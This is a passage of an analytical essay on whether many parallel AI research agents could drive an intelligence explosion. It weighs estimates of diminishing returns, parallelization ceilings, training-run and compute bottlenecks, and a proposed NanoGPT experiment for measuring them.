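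If AI researchers crowd each other as much as people do, the ratio is enough to tell whether progress will accelerate. If they crowd each other more, the result also depends on how much more. In a field where people have λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, AI researchers with λ = 0.6 would still cause an explosion, but AI researchers with λ = 0.4 would not.

### Ord's estimate for swarms

Understanding AI reports that Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, a range he considers "very much in line with estimates from economists" for human teams. If he is right, adding AI agents brings diminishing returns similar to those from adding people.

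The Agensh experiment used the same model and allows a rough check of Ord's estimate. On its pandoc task, a group growing towards 128 agents passed 30% of the tests within half an hour, with an average of about 30 agents at work during that time. A single agent took between two and six hours to pass as many, so the group was 4 to 12 times as fast. For 30 agents, this gives a λ between 0.4 and 0.7. The range is wide and comes from one task, but it is consistent with Ord's estimate.

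If the same exponent held for much larger groups, 10,000 agents would make progress 100 (λ = 0.5) to 630 (λ = 0.7) times as fast as one. Neither Ord's range nor the pandoc runs can confirm that the exponent holds at that scale.

OpenAI can already run 10,000 agents, but its researcher Noam Brown doesn't expect a 100-fold speed-up of AI research any time soon, though he doesn't rule out a threefold one, according to Understanding AI. Crowding can't explain this expectation, because at Ord's values a threefold speed-up would take only 5 to 9 times as many researchers. Something other than the number of agents must be limiting research.

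### The case for an explosion

The most optimistic forecasts start from the number of AI researchers that existing hardware could run. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks with an eight-hour limit. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten. Leading AI companies currently employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that future systems will match human experts and need no more computing power than current ones.

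Chan and colleagues also argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if the companies had only a tenth of their researchers. At λ = 0.5, it would fall to about a third of its present pace. Anyone who finds such a slowdown plausible has reason to expect a large gain from many more researchers, unless returns diminish sharply beyond the current number.

Whether the gain keeps growing depends on the ratio r = λ / β, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, use a similar condition in their 2025 paper on a software intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill (2025), who estimated r from historical data on three subfields of AI. Their central estimates fall between 1.2 and 1.9, but the uncertainty is large, and in two of the three subfields the 90% interval extends well below 1.

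To show how fast progress could become, Chan and colleagues average the three subfields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then raises the growth rate by 31%, because 2^(1.40 − 1.01) = 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster than today after about a year and a half.

Naam objects that this calculation implausibly assumes that doubling research labour makes progress 2.6 times as fast. His arithmetic is correct, since 2^1.40 is about 2.6. A λ above 1 means that researchers make each other more productive, the opposite of crowding, and both Ord and Tadepalli define λ so that it can't exceed 1.

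The high value of r could be an artefact of the data. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting the people who published papers in a subfield, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such a count can be too narrow or too broad. Computing power also grew rapidly over the same period, so the estimate may credit researchers with progress that came from better hardware. Chan and colleagues expect this to bias r upwards.

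The explosion can still happen if λ is below 1, but it would be slower. If r stays the same and λ is 0.6, in the middle of Ord's range, β has to be 0.43. Progress then takes about three years to become ten times faster, rather than one and a half as in the original calculation. Software quality also has to rise about a million-fold in that time, compared with 360-fold originally, so progress is more likely to reach a physical or mathematical limit first.

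### Logarithmic gains

Naam accepts that more agents work faster, but he doubts that they make the discoveries self-improving AI would need, because the gains on harder problems in the largest experiments are logarithmic or weaker. The disagreement makes little difference with ten agents but a very large one with a million. The table below gives the rate of progress relative to a single researcher under each assumption, with the level of technology held fixed.

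| Assumption | 100 researchers | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues' average, λ = 1.40 | 631 | 398,000 | 251 million |
| Eth and Davidson's illustration, λ = 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Ord's upper value, λ = 0.7 | 25 | 631 | 15,800 |
| Ord's lower value, λ = 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Logarithmic, with the same gain from the first doubling as λ = 0.5 | 3.8 | 6.5 | 9.3 |

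In the last row, a million researchers achieve less than a hundred do in the row above it.

Logarithmic returns would also stop an explosion. As A rises, the contribution of the additional AI researchers grows only with the logarithm of A, while the difficulty of finding ideas grows with A^β. Any positive power eventually outgrows a logarithm, so the growth rate eventually falls. Naam states that this argument holds if each doubling of software efficiency takes a fixed percentage more research than the last. Ord shows that if ideas never became harder to find (β = 0), technology would grow as a double exponential even with logarithmic returns, which is faster than exponential growth but doesn't reach infinity in finite time.

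Naam's case is weakest in the step from test scores to research speed. Suppose a single agent's score on a hard task rises by five points whenever it works ten times as long. If ten agents can do in one hour what that agent does in ten, the work divides perfectly and λ is 1. But with a fixed deadline, each tenfold increase in agents still adds only five points. The score rises logarithmically because the remaining parts of the task are harder, which is an effect of β. A logarithmic score curve shows a low λ only if adding agents raises the score by less than adding time in the same proportion. In Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, the group of 100 agents lost its lead in the final result but was still faster than the smaller groups.

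Naam also has evidence that doesn't rely on scores. OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. A power law through these two figures has an exponent of about 0.1. This exponent isn't an estimate of λ, because tokens are not agents and the quality of experiments may have changed. But it fits Brown's modest expectations, and it suggests that experiments are scarcer than the labour to plan them.

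In an earlier essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimated that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Tadepalli is less pessimistic. His model combines data on how fast AI becomes cheaper to run with data on which tasks it can do, and an intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations.

### A cap on usable effort

All of these calculations assume that one more researcher always adds something. Trammell, the head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, rejects this assumption in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Trammell's argument starts from a difference between goods and ideas. A company that builds a second identical factory can make twice as many cars, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing,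 because everybody can already use the first team's idea.

Additional researchers therefore help only if somebody can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Trammell gives the example of trying to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers would manage it in ten minutes, because they have to identify improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many tests in parallel, but somebody has to develop it first.

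Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. At any moment, they put a ceiling on how many researchers a project can use, so the number that counts is

usable researchers = the smaller of L and P

where P is the ceiling. He thinks that in the past P usually rose fast enough for the supply of researchers to be the tighter limit. Historical data would then contain almost no information about P. If automation suddenly multiplies L, the ceiling could become the limit for the first time, and a λ estimated from human research would no longer apply. Chan and colleagues cite Trammell's paper and concede that their equation may fail at extremely large amounts of labour, because in the limit it implies infinite progress in a finite time.

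The outcome depends on how quickly better technology raises the ceiling, and Trammell distinguishes three cases. The table below shows the result in each case, using Chan and colleagues' values for λ and β and assuming that the number of AI researchers doubles each time software efficiency doubles. The last row adds a case in which the ceiling is fixed.

| Rise in the ceiling per doubling of efficiency | Growth rate after the doubling | Outcome |
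|---|---|---|
| 2 times or more | 31% higher | the usual explosion |
| 1.8 times | 13% higher | a slower explosion |
| 1.65 times | unchanged | steady exponential growth |
| none | 50% lower | progress slows down |

The first row assumes the ceiling is high enough at the start. In the third row, automation may still raise the growth rate once, but it doesn't make growth accelerate indefinitely. In that case, a developer with millions of AI researchers would have many more than it could use.

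Trammell doesn't claim to know which case is realistic. A small difference in how fast the ceiling rises separates an explosion from steady growth, and nobody has measured how fast it rises. His argument is therefore a reason to doubt confident forecasts of either outcome. The usual explosion still happens if agents become good enough at dividing work among themselves. Trammell counts Anthropic's agent teams as an example of such "parallelization technology".

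### Serial experiments, scarce chips and duplicate plans

AI research doesn't divide perfectly into parallel work, because researchers have to choose which models to try, and they choose well only if they can learn from earlier results. A company can't avoid this choice by trying every possible model at once and keeping the best. A model with 10 trillion parameters, each a single bit, has 2^(10 trillion) possible versions. Trammell calculates that just storing them with present technology would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

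Each step in training a model depends on the one before, so more chips allow more training runs at once without making each run much shorter. Chan and colleagues say the longest current runs take three months or more. At that length, a company that needs a full training run for each new generation of models can produce at most about four generations a year, however many researchers it has. It could save time by improving one model repeatedly after its main training, or by finding methods that need less training, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much these workarounds can help.

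Ord derives a general result from this limit. If the time needed for one round of improvement, which he calls the generation time, can't fall below some fixed length, AI progress can't become infinite at a finite date, however large each improvement is. For example, if successive quarters bring 10-fold, 100-fold, 1,000-fold and 10,000-fold improvements, the total after a year is 10 billion times the starting level, which is still finite. A minimum generation time therefore rules out the mathematical singularity in some forecasts, but it doesn't rule out very fast progress. Ord expects a period of accelerating growth to end when developers can no longer shorten the generation time.

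Experiments also need chips. If a company employs a thousand times as many AI researchers on the same hardware, each gets a thousandth as much computing power for experiments, and running the researchers takes up some of that power. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this bottleneck mixed. The limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If small experiments reliably predict what works at large scale, researchers can do much more with the same chips. Extrapolating from very small models already works in some cases, but a method that looks good in a small model may fail in a large one.

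Tasks that AI can't do are another limit, and additional copies don't remove it. In Tadepalli's model, people concentrate on those tasks while AI does the rest. The total research effort can then never exceed

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)) times the effort of the human staff alone

where α is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. With his value of σ = 0.61, unlimited AI labour raises research effort at most 6-fold when AI can do half of the tasks, and 366-fold when it can do nine tenths. At λ = 0.6, the 6-fold increase makes progress about three times as fast. That happens to match the speed-up that Brown considers possible, although he didn't base his figure on this model.

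Finally, Trammell argues that a million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid redundant work, learn from each other's results and pursue different promising directions. In Anthropic's tests on jailbreaks, even teams of five soon converged on similar methods, so a million copies would need much better coordination than those teams had.

### Advantages that human teams lack

AI researchers also have advantages that could raise λ or the ceiling. A new instance starts with everything the model knows and can receive another instance's complete context, code and experiment logs, while a new human colleague needs years of education and months to learn the project. Trammell expects these advantages to cause a large jump in the number of researchers who can work together productively.

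But copying raises the ceiling only once, and after that the ceiling rises only as fast as developers improve the tools for coordination. If the ceiling for people is 1,000 and perfect copying raises it to 100,000, a company with 20 million AI researchers still has 200 times as many as it can use. Copying also works less well in practice than in principle, as Anthropic's compiler project showed.

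Developers could also deliberately make AI researchers differ from one another. Trammell concedes that instances of one model are currently much less diverse than a human team of the same size. A hundred Einsteins, he writes, might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. But he expects AI instances to eventually become more diverse than human teams, because developers can change a neural network far more easily than a human brain. They could train each instance on different material or let it keep learning from its own work.

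The evidence so far supports only part of this hope. Separate fine-tuning does produce models with very different strengths, such as the specialists in code and mathematics that Li and colleagues combined. But research teams need members who disagree about what to try next, and having different strengths doesn't guarantee that. Fine-tuning thousands of instances in different directions would also take computing power that the company could use for experiments.

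The most important reply may be that each AI researcher can become smarter. In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this absurd for AI research, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, which determines how much AI labour the computers supply.

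Tadepalli's results suggest that an explosion needs improvements in both capability and efficiency. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of computers has to cover more and more tasks with the same amount of AI labour. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress. Both returns have to be above 1, and he estimates 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide uncertainty. The return to efficiency is the lower of the two in 80% of his simulations, which suggests that the supply of AI labour is more likely to prevent an explosion than the quality of each AI researcher. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, so the true chance of an explosion could be lower than 49%.

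Chan and colleagues add that better judgement might be worth more than the equation implies, since even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. Naam also thinks self-improvement needs conceptual breakthroughs, and doubts that running more copies of today's models will produce them. Both views imply that a company should care more about the quality of its next model than about the number of copies it can run.

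Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, predicts much faster gains in AI capabilities within a year or two as AI automates AI research (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He says billions of agents that think much faster than people and are better at almost everything might soon follow. Faster thinking would shorten the time spent reasoning and writing code but not the time a training run takes, so experiments would take up a growing share of research time.

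### An experiment on NanoGPT

Trammell proposes to measure directly how many agents a research project can use. Increasingly large groups of AI agents would work for a fixed period on one well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small program for training language models, more efficient. The experimenters would find the group size beyond which additional agents mostly duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. They would then improve the agents' coordination tools to see how quickly that limit rises.

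As Trammell points out, it is hard to separate crowding from the growing difficulty of further progress. Jones's equation provides a possible way. If a group of constant size N starts from a given program, the time it needs to reach a given level of efficiency is proportional to N^(−λ). Every group that reaches that level has used up the same share of the easy ideas, so β cancels out when their times are compared. For example, if one agent needs 30 hours to cut NanoGPT's training time by a fifth and ten agents need 10 hours, λ is log 3 / log 10, or 0.48. The extra time each group needs for the next fifth then gives an estimate of β.

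The experimenters would also have to decide how to allocate chips. If every agent gets its own, the experiment measures the effects of crowding and duplicate plans. If every group gets the same total number of chips, whatever its size, the experiment also measures the effect of the computing shortage a real company would face. Running both versions would show how much each bottleneck contributes.

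In July 2026, Trammell wrote that researchers had barely studied the question, and the published experiments include only parts of the experiment he proposed. Agensh varied the number of agents but had them rebuild existing programs. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* had agents work on training a small language model, but its team of four was too small to show where adding agents stops helping.
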